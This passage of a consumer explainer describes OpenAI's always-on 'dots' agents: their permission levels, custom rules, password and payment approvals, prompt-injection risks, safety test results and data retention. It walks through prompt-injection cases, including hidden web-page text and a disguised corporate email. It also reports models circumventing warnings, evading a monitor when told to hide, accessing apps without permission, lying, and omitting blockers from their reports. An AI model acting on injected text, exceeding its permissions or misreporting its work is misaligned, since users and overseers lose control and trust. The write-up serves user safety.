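| Open files on the user's own computer | Yes, the user has to give it access |
| Sign in to a website with a saved login | Yes |
| Pay with ChatGPT Wallet | Yes, for every purchase |
| Send an email or change an event during its own research | Not allowed |
| Text anyone other than its user from its phone number | Not allowed |

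### Choosing how often an app asks

ChatGPT has up to four permission levels for a connected app. They should apply to dots as well.

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely, but it asks before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes alone. It may ask about a riskier action or refuse it.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra approval requests for everything the app supports.

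"Allow read actions" is a sensible starting point for most new users. Under "Always ask", a dot that watches an inbox overnight would have to wait for its user's approval before each check. OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer it, although it may be available for an individual app or connected account.

The user sets the general level in Settings, under Plugins and then Permissions. The user can also choose a different level for one account by opening the plugin, finding the account under Connected accounts and selecting Settings from its menu. Ana, the piano teacher in the earlier example, could set her teaching calendar to "Allow read actions". If her dot then tried to move a lesson, she would get a request and could decline it. None of the four levels forbids changes altogether, so she should also keep her instruction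 not to change the calendar.

When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. "Allow once" covers only that action. The card may also offer "Allow low-risk actions", which applies to future actions through the same account, or "Always allow", which stops ChatGPT from asking again about supported actions. A user in a hurry can easily choose a lasting permission while meaning to approve one email.

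OpenAI offers "Always allow" only for some personal accounts that the user has connected, and never for actions that need additional safety review.

### Writing Custom Rules

Custom Rules are most useful for decisions that depend on the user's preferences. One user may be happy for a dot to accept meeting invitations, while another wants to see each one first.

In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell sees a big difference between letting AI find a better internet deal and letting it sign up with a new provider. A failed search costs nothing, but a new contract may come with a cancellation fee, so a good first rule is that a dot should ask before signing up.

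OpenAI's examples of actions that may need additional review suggest several more rules. The wording here is only illustrative.

| Possible rule | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| Look for better deals, but ask before you sign up for, switch or cancel anything. | A contract the user didn't want, or a gap in service |
| Draft messages to other people, but let me read them before you send them. | A mistake or private remark that the user can't take back |
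| Ask before you give anyone my health, financial or identity details. | Disclosure to the wrong person or website |
| Never delete a file. Make a copy before you edit one. | Lost work |
| Do not change passwords, sharing settings or security settings. | A locked account, or access for a stranger |
| Ask before you start a free trial. | A charge when the trial ends |

Some of these may repeat the default rules, but that does little harm. They protect a user who later gives an app broader permission and forgets about it.

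A rule should describe an action the dot can recognize. "Be careful with money" leaves the dot to decide what counts as careful, while "ask before you agree to any payment" is much harder to misread. A limit that applies to only one job belongs in the instruction for that job. Otherwise, a rule Ana wrote for parents' emails might also stop the dot from answering a piano tuner.

It makes sense to set the most important limits in the app's permission setting as well as in a Custom Rule. That way, if the dot misreads the rule, ChatGPT should still ask before it makes the change.

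### Signing in to a website

When a dot needs to log in to a website that has no plugin, such as a store's order page, it can use a login saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's Password Manager. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) and 1Password's explanation describe the main steps.

1. The user connects 1Password or saves the login in ChatGPT's Password Manager. The user can see which manager is connected under Passwords in ChatGPT's Settings.

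2. The dot reaches a login page and asks to sign in. At this point the user should check the website's address and, if there are several accounts, which one the dot wants to use.

3. The user approves or denies the request. With 1Password, this happens through 1Password itself.

4. The password manager supplies the login, and the dot continues in its cloud browser.

5. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor.

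OpenAI says the AI model doesn't see the password when a dot signs in through 1Password. 1Password describes the same protection for several agents, including dots, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude. According to its instructions for Claude, the user sees which login Claude has requested and can approve it, choose another or refuse. Once the user chooses a login, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills it in through a separate channel. 1Password says the password and any one-time code never enter the model's context, the text it works from. The connection for dots probably works similarly.

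ChatGPT's Password Manager may also hide passwords from the model, but this is less certain because Xcelcor mentions that assurance only for 1Password. With ChatGPT's manager, the user trusts OpenAI both to store the password and to run the agent that uses it. Someone who already pays for 1Password therefore has good reason to use it here. Anyone else would have to weigh the cost of another subscription, since 1Password offers only a 14-day free trial.

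Hiding the password does not limit what a dot can do once it has signed in. On an airline's website, for example, it could presumably see past trips and reach the page for canceling a booking. The default rules, Custom Rules and OpenAI's check therefore still matter after sign-in.

The user approves the login once, and the website sets how long it lasts. A bank may end a session after a few minutes of inactivity, while a store may keep a customer signed in for months. So a login that the user approves for one refund in December might still be open in February.

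The user can end a session early by clearing the cookies. Many websites also let users sign out of all devices, which should include the dot's browser. Disconnecting the password manager would probably not end the session, because the cookies keep the browser signed in without the password.

Xcelcor recommends checking a few settings before approving the first login: which websites the dot may open (under Cloud browser settings), what it remembers, and whether OpenAI may train its models on the dot's work. Limiting the websites is especially helpful against prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. OpenAI says its protections reduce that risk but do not remove it.

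### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet lets a dot pay at an online store without seeing the user's card number. It is available to Plus and Pro subscribers in the US. When OpenAI introduced it for Pro in November, users had to be at least 18, with an eligible US-issued card and a US billing address. The same conditions presumably apply to Plus.

The user first asks the dot to add a card to Wallet. When the dot is ready to check out, it shows the user the store, the items, the total and the selected card. The user then authorizes the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID or Touch ID. Wallet gives the store a substitute payment credential, so neither the dot nor the store receives the real card details.

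The user has to approve every purchase, however small. People can use OpenAI's general permission settings to skip some approval requests for other actions, but they should not expect to do that with Wallet.

According to the release notes, the details a user reviews before approving a payment do not include the delivery address or the store's return terms. A dot could therefore order the right sweater at the right price but send it to an old address the store has on file. The user can ask the dot for these details before approving the payment, and should check them again in the store's confirmation.

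OpenAI warns that approving a purchase does not mean the store has accepted the order, and some websites may not support purchases by agents. Someone who approves a hotel booking and hears nothing more should check with the hotel before assuming they have a room or trying to pay again.

When an order goes wrong, the user keeps the card's usual protections for "qualifying disputes", so the card issuer's rules decide the case. A user whose package never arrives may well have a claim. A sweater in the wrong size would be harder to dispute if the size was on the screen when the user approved the purchase, and the store's return policy is the more likely remedy.

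A dot might also spend money without Wallet. Many people have a card saved in their account at a store or delivery service, and a dot that signs in might be able to order with it. 1Password suggests letting an agent use Instacart or DoorDash to order groceries. OpenAI includes purchases among the actions that may need additional review, so the dot should ask before ordering. But the request would not necessarily include Wallet's biometric check, and the store would charge the user's real card. A Custom Rule that covers all payments is useful here, including for users in Europe, who don't have Wallet.

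### The television refund, step by step

In OpenAI's example, a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, and the dot needs the user's approval before it starts the refund request. OpenAI mentions only this approval, but the user may have to consent at several other points. The table assumes that the dot finds the purchase in a connected inbox, as in Keverenge's version of the example.

| Step | Is consent needed? | What the user should check |
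|---|---|---|
| Connect the inbox | Yes, once, during setup | That it is the account with the receipt |
| Find the receipt | No new consent if the app allows reading | Nothing yet |
| See the lower price | No, if the price is on a public page | Nothing yet |
| Read the price-match policy | No | Nothing yet |
| Start the refund request | Yes, in OpenAI's own example | The order, the exact model, the amount and the form of the refund |
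| Sign in to the store | Yes, if the request requires an account and the dot is not already signed in | The website's address and the login |
| Send the request by email | Possibly a separate approval, depending on the app's permissions | The recipient and any attachments |
| Answer the store's questions | Probably, if the store wants financial or identity details | Whether the store really needs them |
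| Accept an alternative, such as store credit | It should be, because the user agreed to ask for a refund | The value and expiration date of the credit |

A refund may need only one approval. If the dot has already signed in and the store accepts the claim through a simple form, the user might approve the request and hear nothing more until the money arrives.

If the store rejects the price match but still accepts returns, the dot could suggest returning the television and buying it again at the lower price. The user's approval of the original refund request should not cover this. The user would need to agree to the return, which involves packing up the television, and to approve a new payment if the purchase goes through Wallet.

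Price-match policies usually have a deadline, so the user could lose the $300 if a request for approval sits unread for a week. To avoid this, the user could let the dot submit price-match claims without asking, up to a certain amount and only to stores where the user has bought something. This is fairly safe because the worst likely result is a rejected claim. OpenAI's check might still require approval.

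### When there are too many requests

An approval request protects the user only if they read it. A dot that asks about every small step could lead its user to approve requests without reading them, much as people dismiss cookie notices on websites. This problem is known as approval fatigue.

Suppose a dot sends ten requests a day and one in 300 contains a serious mistake. The user would see about one bad request a month, after approving hundreds of good ones. The mistake might be a single wrong digit in an invoice, on a card that otherwise looks like the others.

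Payment companies also have to decide when an agent needs permission. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects people to approve most purchases by AI agents at first, through notifications. Visa's Forestell said full trust would take time, and asked readers to "imagine you do that a thousand times". After that many approvals, a user may have good reason to trust the agent, or may be approving purchases without reading the notifications.

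Early accounts of dots don't describe this as a serious problem. Voorhees found the pace of access requests comfortable, and the tester whose dot found a forgotten invoice had an obvious reason to read that approval. But Voorhees wrote three days after the launch, when dots could not yet sign in with saved passwords or pay through Wallet. Someone who uses a dot for months and connects more accounts could have a different experience.

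Giving a dot broad permission reduces the number of approval requests, but the user loses a chance to catch mistakes before the dot acts. This matters more for a dot than for an agent that works while its user watches, because a dot often works unattended and a mistake may go unnoticed until the user opens the activity view or hears from someone else. The retired ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain websites, and OpenAI still warned that its safeguards did not eliminate all risks.

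The better way to reduce approval requests is to allow specific actions that are easy to reverse. A user could let the dot label emails or save drafts, but still require approval before it sends an email. After a few weeks, the user can review their approvals. If they have accepted 40 similar calendar changes without correcting any, it is reasonable to set a rule that allows those changes. The case for dropping approval is weaker after 40 payments, because one wrong payment could cost more than the time saved is worth.

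Users can also ask the dot to collect non-urgent requests and present them once a day. People are more likely to read ten requests at a quiet moment than ten that interrupt them at work, though the number of decisions stays the same. Urgent requests, such as a refund with a deadline the next day, should still come right away.

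## What can go wrong, and what protects users?

A dot might email a tax document to a stranger for different reasons. An email in the user's inbox might contain hidden instructions to forward the document. The dot might confuse two contacts with the same first name. Or the user might have told it to "deal with my inbox" without saying which messages it could answer. The protections depend on the cause. OpenAI trains its models to ignore hidden instructions, and limits what a dot can do in case that training fails. The dot's own mistakes can be harder to notice, because the dot also writes the summary of its work. Vague requests are the easiest of these problems for users to fix themselves.

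### Instructions hidden in a page or email

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can't always distinguish which text it should follow. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in a page, email or file, which the model may treat as part of its task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, except that the target is the AI system.

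*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a harmless test with a fake council web page about garbage collection. The page gave the price as £52 a year, but it also contained text, invisible to human visitors, asking any AI assistant to say the service was free. Four of the six instructions Saxton planted reached the AI model looking like ordinary page text.

Hidden text can also change the task an assistant performs. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave an algebra quiz to Codex and to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and asked for complete answer sheets. One version of the quiz contained an extra problem that software could read but a person could not see. Both assistants solved it, even though they had detected something odd about the document. The algebra was correct, but they had done work their user didn't know about.

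A dot searching for an apartment could run into the same trick. A landlord might add invisible text to a listing, asking AI assistants to rank it first. If the dot complied, its user would get a plausible shortlist in the wrong order and would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Why dots are especially exposed

A bad shortlist is a nuisance, but the danger is greater when the same agent can read private information and send messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous when misused, such as sending information to someone else.

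An attacker may be able to use a dot connected to Gmail to steal private information. Anyone who knows the user's address can send the dot text to read, the inbox is full of private information, and the dot may be able to send mail. Removing any one of these three conditions makes theft much harder. For example, a dot that reads private email but can't send anything has no easy way to leak it.

Dots also read new material while their users are asleep or busy, so a malicious email can reach a Dot without anyone opening a chat to ask about it.

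The most effective attacks no longer look like crude commands. OpenAI describes a 2025 example, reported to it by outside security researchers, in which an email read like a routine follow-up about a corporate restructuring. The email claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie.

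### How OpenAI limits the damage

OpenAI designs its agents assuming that some attacks will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so a sensible company trains its staff and caps the refunds they can give.

The table lists the main protections. The gaps are mostly inferences from how each one works.

| Protection | What it does | What could still go wrong |
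|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to recognize and ignore instructions from outsiders | A new kind of attack may get through |
| Read-only research | Keeps a dot from sending messages, changing connected apps or controlling a browser during research nobody requested | The dot may suggest something harmful, and the user may approve it |
| Safe Url, a check on outgoing information | Detects when ChatGPT is about to pass something from a conversation to a third party, then asks the user or blocks it | It doesn't correct a biased answer |
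| Approvals and the check before acting | Stop or question a risky action | The user may approve without reading |
| Monitoring | Scans for attacks and blocks them | The first victims of a new attack may have no protection |

The detail about browser control comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), which also reports that users still have to change passwords themselves. Dots probably use Safe Url, but this is less certain because OpenAI described it in March, before dots existed.

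OpenAI has acknowledged that firm guarantees against prompt injection are "challenging" and that the work will take years, The Decoder reported in December 2025. The company had just updated the agent in its web browser, Atlas, after its automated testing found a new class of attacks.

The programmer Simon Willison had already welcomed OpenAI's plan to respond quickly to new attacks, because the company can look for patterns across all its users. But a quick response doesn't protect the people an attack reaches before OpenAI knows about it.

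In June, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* that OpenAI had also introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for the small set of users who might need stronger security. Lockdown Mode launched almost four months before dots, and it is unclear whether it covers dots. A journalist with confidential sources, for instance, should find out before connecting an inbox.

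### How often attacks succeed in tests

The best figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests on the model behind dots. OpenAI added an appendix about dots on the day they launched.

One set of tests tried 1,810 attacks on agents that were writing code, using software tools or operating a computer. The attacks, collected earlier in 2026, came from Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, and aimed at harms such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments. With 15 attempts at a scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

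OpenAI also used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to test dots themselves. In each of 100 trials, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them malicious. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In a harder test, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email based on the dot's responses, and it failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

These results are encouraging, but zero successes in 100 simulated inboxes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train GPT-6 Astra, so the model may be better prepared for this attacker than for one using new methods. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI and some worked, although that test did not use the complete dots setup.

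Human testers also attacked dots, posing as coworkers, online marketplaces and other agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and the testers' attempts to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address all failed. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI then changed its approval rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

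OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities. It argues that this was acceptable because exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several services. Users can lower their risk by limiting what they allow a dot to do.

### Mistakes with no attacker involved

A dot can also go beyond its instructions when nobody is trying to trick it. OpenAI's tests use difficult or ambiguous situations, so the rates below are probably higher than in everyday use.

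| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Workplace tasks with many chances to do harm | Harmful outcomes in 3.0% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both with approval rules |
| A harder set of workplace tasks, using dots | Severe problems in 0.84% of cases |
| The task or permissions change partway through | Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission |
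| A series of related tasks with shifting limits | Moderate violations in 8.6% of cases with five tasks in between, and 19.7% with ten |
| A warning forbids an action | GPT-6 Astra tried to get around it in 15% to 17% of cases |
| Misleading hints encourage the dot to act | No improper actions in 151 tasks |

The result for a series of tasks is probably the most relevant to ordinary users, because a personal dot handles everything in one long conversation. As more tasks came between the first and the last, dots more often carried information from one job into another or edited a shared document without permission. OpenAI saw no severe harm in this test. The users in these simulations often hadn't said that the limits had changed, so the dot had to infer the new limits from context.

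A user can avoid some of this by restating the limits when a new job begins. For instance, permission to share a calendar with a sister while planning a party shouldn't carry over to the next family event, and the user can say so in one sentence.

OpenAI also tested whether an agent with more time would try harder to get around obstacles. It gave GPT-6 Astra simulated deadlines from four minutes to a year and found no such trend in how the model handled warnings. The one-year result is hard to interpret because the model spent less simulated time on its tasks with that deadline.

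Monitoring should catch some of the remaining mistakes, but it has weaknesses too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to avoid detection, it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that summons OpenAI's security team. A more sensitive monitor that could see the model's full reasoning and actions missed almost nothing. Because the model was told to hide, these tests don't show that dots hide things from their users in normal work.

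### The model OpenAI held back

On Monday, September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October, because its researchers had safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, which would have made it an obvious candidate for an always-on agent.

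*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the company's explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Jain said the new model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions and at reporting what it had done. It was also more persistent. According to TechSpot, Jain said OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

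Persistence helps an agent when a website fails to load and it has to try again, but causes trouble when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction, such as a login page for an account the agent has no permission to use. If the agent gets past the login and leaves this out of its report, it also hides the unauthorized access from the user.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that Astra had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards. Other coverage called the decision a delay, so it was not entirely clear at the time whether a version of the model might be released later.

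Dots launched the next day, and OpenAI stressed that they ran on the older GPT-6 Astra. But Sam Altman did not mention the withheld model in the keynote (Huamani, 2026, *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*, Associated Press). He instead encouraged people to delegate ambitious work to a dot, as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (*Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, CBS News).

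OpenAI had announced the decision the day before and published its safety tests for dots on launch day, so it was not hiding the episode. The criticism of the keynote is still fair, because OpenAI was asking viewers to trust an agent with their accounts, and many of them will never read a system card.

The decision is mildly reassuring because it shows that bad test results can stop a release, but it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is safe enough for every task. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" and warns that safety tests will become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them.

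### What a summary may leave out

OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. One of these is presumably the "Blocker Deception" test in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

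OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 as a model for ChatGPT Work, Codex and outside developers, and it is unclear whether dots now use it. The finding may still matter to dot users, because a dot can hand jobs to Work and Codex and pass on the results.

GPT-6 Astra has a milder version of the same problem. In one test, OpenAI gave it tasks that called for a web search but made the search tool unavailable. Across various time limits, 2.5% to 3.3% of its final answers didn't mention that the tool was unavailable, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

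Omissions are harder to catch than false statements for a user who reads only a dot's summary. For example, a dot comparing three internet providers might fail to load one provider's website and report the cheaper of the other two as the best offer it found. Every sentence in the summary would be true, but the user might sign a contract without knowing that the dot never checked the third provider, which could have been cheaper.

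Users can ask the dot to end each report with a list of anything it could not open, check or finish. This should help, because OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex substantially reduced GPT-6.2's omissions. The list won't include everything, since the same model would write it.

For an important decision, it is safer to look at the original material, either on a provider's website or in the dot's cloud computer. It also helps to test a summary occasionally by checking whether it includes one item the dot should have found.

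### Requests that leave too much open

Users can create risks by giving overly broad instructions. OpenAI warns against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A malicious email can more easily mislead the agent when almost any action could seem to be part of the job. Even without an attacker, the dot has to guess what the user would want.

| Broad request | A possible mistake | A safer version |
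|---|---|---|
| Deal with my inbox. | The dot accepts an invitation the user was still considering. | List the messages that need an answer this week. Don't reply to any. |
| Cut my monthly bills. | It cancels a service another family member uses. | List my subscriptions and their prices. Don't cancel anything. |
| Organize the team's folder. | It moves a file a colleague is editing. | Suggest a new folder structure and wait for me to agree. |

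OpenAI provides some backup by having a separate AI model automatically review risky actions. OpenAI tested this reviewer on anonymized records from its employees' dots, altered so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had permitted it. The reviewer generally caught the problem, but it did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, as happens when a request is vague.

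A dot is safer when it can access only what its task requires. For example, someone who posts a malicious apartment listing can steal much less through a dot that can't read the user's email.

### Incidents since the launch

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a dot leaking its user's data, making an unauthorized purchase or being manipulated by a real prompt injection attack. This is weak evidence that dots are safe, because they have been available for only about ten weeks and Plus subscribers have just begun to use them. Attackers will also have more reason to target dots as the number of users grows.

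Similar products have already had problems. TechSpot describes a case in which Meta's Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over. In July, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that security experts had warned of a flaw in an OpenAI product separate from Dots, which could have let an attacker create malicious agents through a single phishing link.

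The incidents that become public are likely to be the obvious ones, such as a stranger at the door or a charge on a credit card. Users might never find out if their dot skipped a provider or moved a sponsored apartment to the top of a list.

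## What does a dot know about its user, and why did Europe wait?

A dot uses ChatGPT's memory and also collects information from connected apps, the user's corrections and its own work. Most of this stays on OpenAI's systems until the user deletes it, and on personal plans OpenAI may train its models on it unless the user opts out. Data protection law is the most likely reason Europeans got dots two months late, but OpenAI does not appear to have named the laws or regulators involved.

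### What comes from ChatGPT's memory

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (the user's standing notes to ChatGPT), files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The sources depend on the user's plan and region. A dot might therefore have details of a trip from an old chat or from an airline receipt in the user's Gmail.

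In June, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory from a list of stored facts to a system that combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026). This suits a dot, which needs current information about its user, such as their latest address. But the article warns that the change limits the audit trail, so users may find it harder to tell where a memory came from.

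ChatGPT also decides much of what goes into memory. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had initiated most of them, and they often included psychological or personal details. The study covered ChatGPT's memory in general, not dots.

Users should check their ChatGPT memories before creating a dot, because a wrong memory can cause more trouble with a dot than in an ordinary chat. An outdated memory that someone is looking for a job might skew an answer or two in a chat, but it might lead a dot to spend a week collecting job listings.

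### Where the information stays and how to delete it

Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company removes information from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it, with some exceptions. OpenAI's general help page about personal accounts lists the same period for deleted chats. The table applies these rules to dots, so some entries are inferences.

| What a dot can hold | Where it is | How long it stays | How to inspect or delete it |
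|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | OpenAI's systems | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Settings, under Personalization |
| What it learns from feedback | Probably the dot's own saved memories, as well as its conversation | Probably until the user deletes those memories or the dot | Ask the dot what it has learned, and correct it; deleting the dot also deletes its saved memories |
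| The conversation with the dot | OpenAI's systems | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Read it in ChatGPT; after deleting the dot, delete the archived conversation too |
| Content from connected apps | The original stays in the app; any copies are with OpenAI | As long as the chat, memory or file that contains the copy | Delete each copy; disconnecting the app only ends future access |
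| Files on the cloud computer | The dot's virtual machine on OpenAI's servers | Unclear, though the 30-day rule probably applies after deletion | Open the cloud computer, or ask the dot to list its files and delete some |
| Browsing data | The dot's cloud browser | Probably until the user clears it, though logins can expire sooner | Settings, under Cloud browser and then Browser data |

OpenAI introduced the last of these controls in August for the browser in ChatGPT Work. It lets users delete their history for one website or all of them. Dots very likely use the same control.

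The row about files is the least certain. A dot may save drafts, downloads and spreadsheets over several months, and it is unclear whether OpenAI erases the whole virtual machine when the user deletes the dot. It is safer to delete any sensitive files before deleting the dot.

Deleting a chat does not immediately delete what ChatGPT learned from it. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) cites OpenAI's help pages to show that a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat behind it. Tech Times reports that deleting a chat does not erase ChatGPT's memories of it at all. The safest course is to delete both the chat and the memory.

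Suppose a dot reads an email from a clinic and puts the appointment in a travel plan. The appointment might be in the inbox, the dot's conversation, the travel plan and ChatGPT's memory. If the dot looked up directions on the clinic's website, the site is in the browsing history too. Even after the user deletes every other copy, ChatGPT might retrieve the appointment from Gmail again, unless the user also deletes the email or disconnects Gmail.

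OpenAI also keeps some information after a user deletes it. Its European policy allows this for fraud and security reasons, for legal demands such as a subpoena, and for payment records, including those for purchases made through ChatGPT. If the user had allowed training, the policy also lets OpenAI keep content it has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details.

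A user who wants to keep a question out of memory can ask it in a temporary chat, which is simpler than deleting things afterward. Temporary chats don't create or update memories. OpenAI doesn't train on these chats unless the user saves them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The user has to ask ChatGPT rather than the dot, because the dot has its own permanent conversation.

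### Whether OpenAI trains its models on a dot's work

OpenAI may train its models on Plus and Pro users' content, including prompts, responses and files, unless they opt out. In its European policy, OpenAI also counts data from connected services as user content, so an email that a dot reads in Gmail could become training material.

By default, OpenAI does not train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, though an organization can choose to share its data where OpenAI offers that option. If a freelancer on Plus and a client with a Business seat give their dots the same document, the default settings therefore allow OpenAI to train on the freelancer's copy but not the client's.

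A user on a personal plan can opt out by opening Settings, selecting Data controls and turning off "Improve the model for everyone". The same place has an "Include web browsing" switch, which OpenAI treats as independent of another setting, "Help improve browsing & search", so a user who wants to share as little as possible would need to review all three. It is unclear whether the browsing switches cover a dot's cloud browser.

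It is best to opt out before connecting an inbox, because opting out later should stop OpenAI from using new content but may not remove material the company has already separated from the account.

Under the European policy, OpenAI uses content for training if the user has enabled training "or if you provide feedback", which could matter to people who correct their dot often. "Feedback" probably refers to rating a response with the feedback buttons. Telling a dot that its summaries are too long is also feedback in the everyday sense, but it would be odd if this overrode a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI could settle the question with a sentence about dots. Until it does, people who have opted out may want to avoid the rating buttons when a response contains something private.

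Even if a user opts out of training, a limited number of authorized OpenAI employees and contractors may still look at their content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or deal with legal matters. OpenAI logs this access and asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". That advice is reasonable for a chatbot, where the user chooses what to type, but it is much harder to follow with a dot that searches an inbox by itself.

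Advertising is less of a concern. OpenAI's personalized ads are for people on the Free and Go plans, which don't include dots, and the company says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers.

### People who never agreed to any of this

An inbox contains other people's information. Ana, the piano teacher in the earlier example, accepted OpenAI's terms and connected her teaching account. The parents who write to her did neither, and they may mention a child's illness or a divorce when they ask to move a lesson.

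If Ana leaves training turned on, OpenAI may use the parents' emails that her dot has read, and only she can turn it off. OpenAI tries to remove personal identifiers from its training data where possible, and trains its models to refuse requests for private details such as a person's address. These measures make a future model less likely to give a parent's phone number to a stranger. Removing names offers less protection when friends or neighbors would recognize the story anyway.

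In Europe, the parents do have legal rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects anyone whose personal information a company handles, including people who aren't its customers. The company needs a legal basis for each use of that information. OpenAI's basis for providing ChatGPT is mostly its contract with the user. The parents have no such contract, so OpenAI would probably have to handle their emails on the basis of "legitimate interests", which means weighing its own interests against theirs. It already relies on this basis to train its models.

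People can object when a company uses their data on that basis, and they can ask for a copy or for deletion. But a parent would first have to know that Ana uses a dot. OpenAI would then have to find the parent's messages in Ana's account without revealing anything private about her. The European policy has a passage about people in an address book that a user uploads, including those who don't use OpenAI's services, but no equivalent passage about people whose emails ChatGPT or a dot reads.

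Ana might have duties too. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which should cover someone whose dot sorts messages from relatives. But Ana runs a business, so if she taught in Europe she would probably have to tell parents how she handles their information. Turning off training and mentioning the dot in an email to parents would be a sensible start wherever she lives.

### The approvals behind the European delay

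Ortiz blames slow regulatory approvals but names no law or authority. OpenAI does not appear to have provided the details, so any explanation has to rest on circumstantial evidence.

The list of countries is the best clue to why OpenAI delayed dots, and it suggests the reason was data protection law. The UK and Switzerland are outside the EU, and most of the EU's recent technology laws don't apply there. But the UK kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, Switzerland has a similar law, and OpenAI has one privacy policy for exactly the regions where it held dots back. Dots also read private messages, remember what they find and act on it, which is the kind of processing that data protection regulators usually want to understand. Such a delay would not be unusual. In July, Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported research linking these rules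 to slower releases of language models.

The word "approvals" doesn't quite fit the GDPR, which generally doesn't require a company to get approval before it launches a product. The company has to assess the risks itself, and must consult a regulator first only if a high risk remains after it has added protections. "Approvals" could loosely describe that consultation, or informal talks in which OpenAI answered regulators' questions until they had no more.

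If OpenAI talked to data protection authorities, Ireland's was probably the most important, because OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary is legally responsible for personal data from the EEA and Switzerland. OpenAI's American company is responsible for the data of people in the UK, which has its own regulator.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, is a less likely explanation for the delay. On August 31, four weeks before dots launched, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and giving outsiders access to data.

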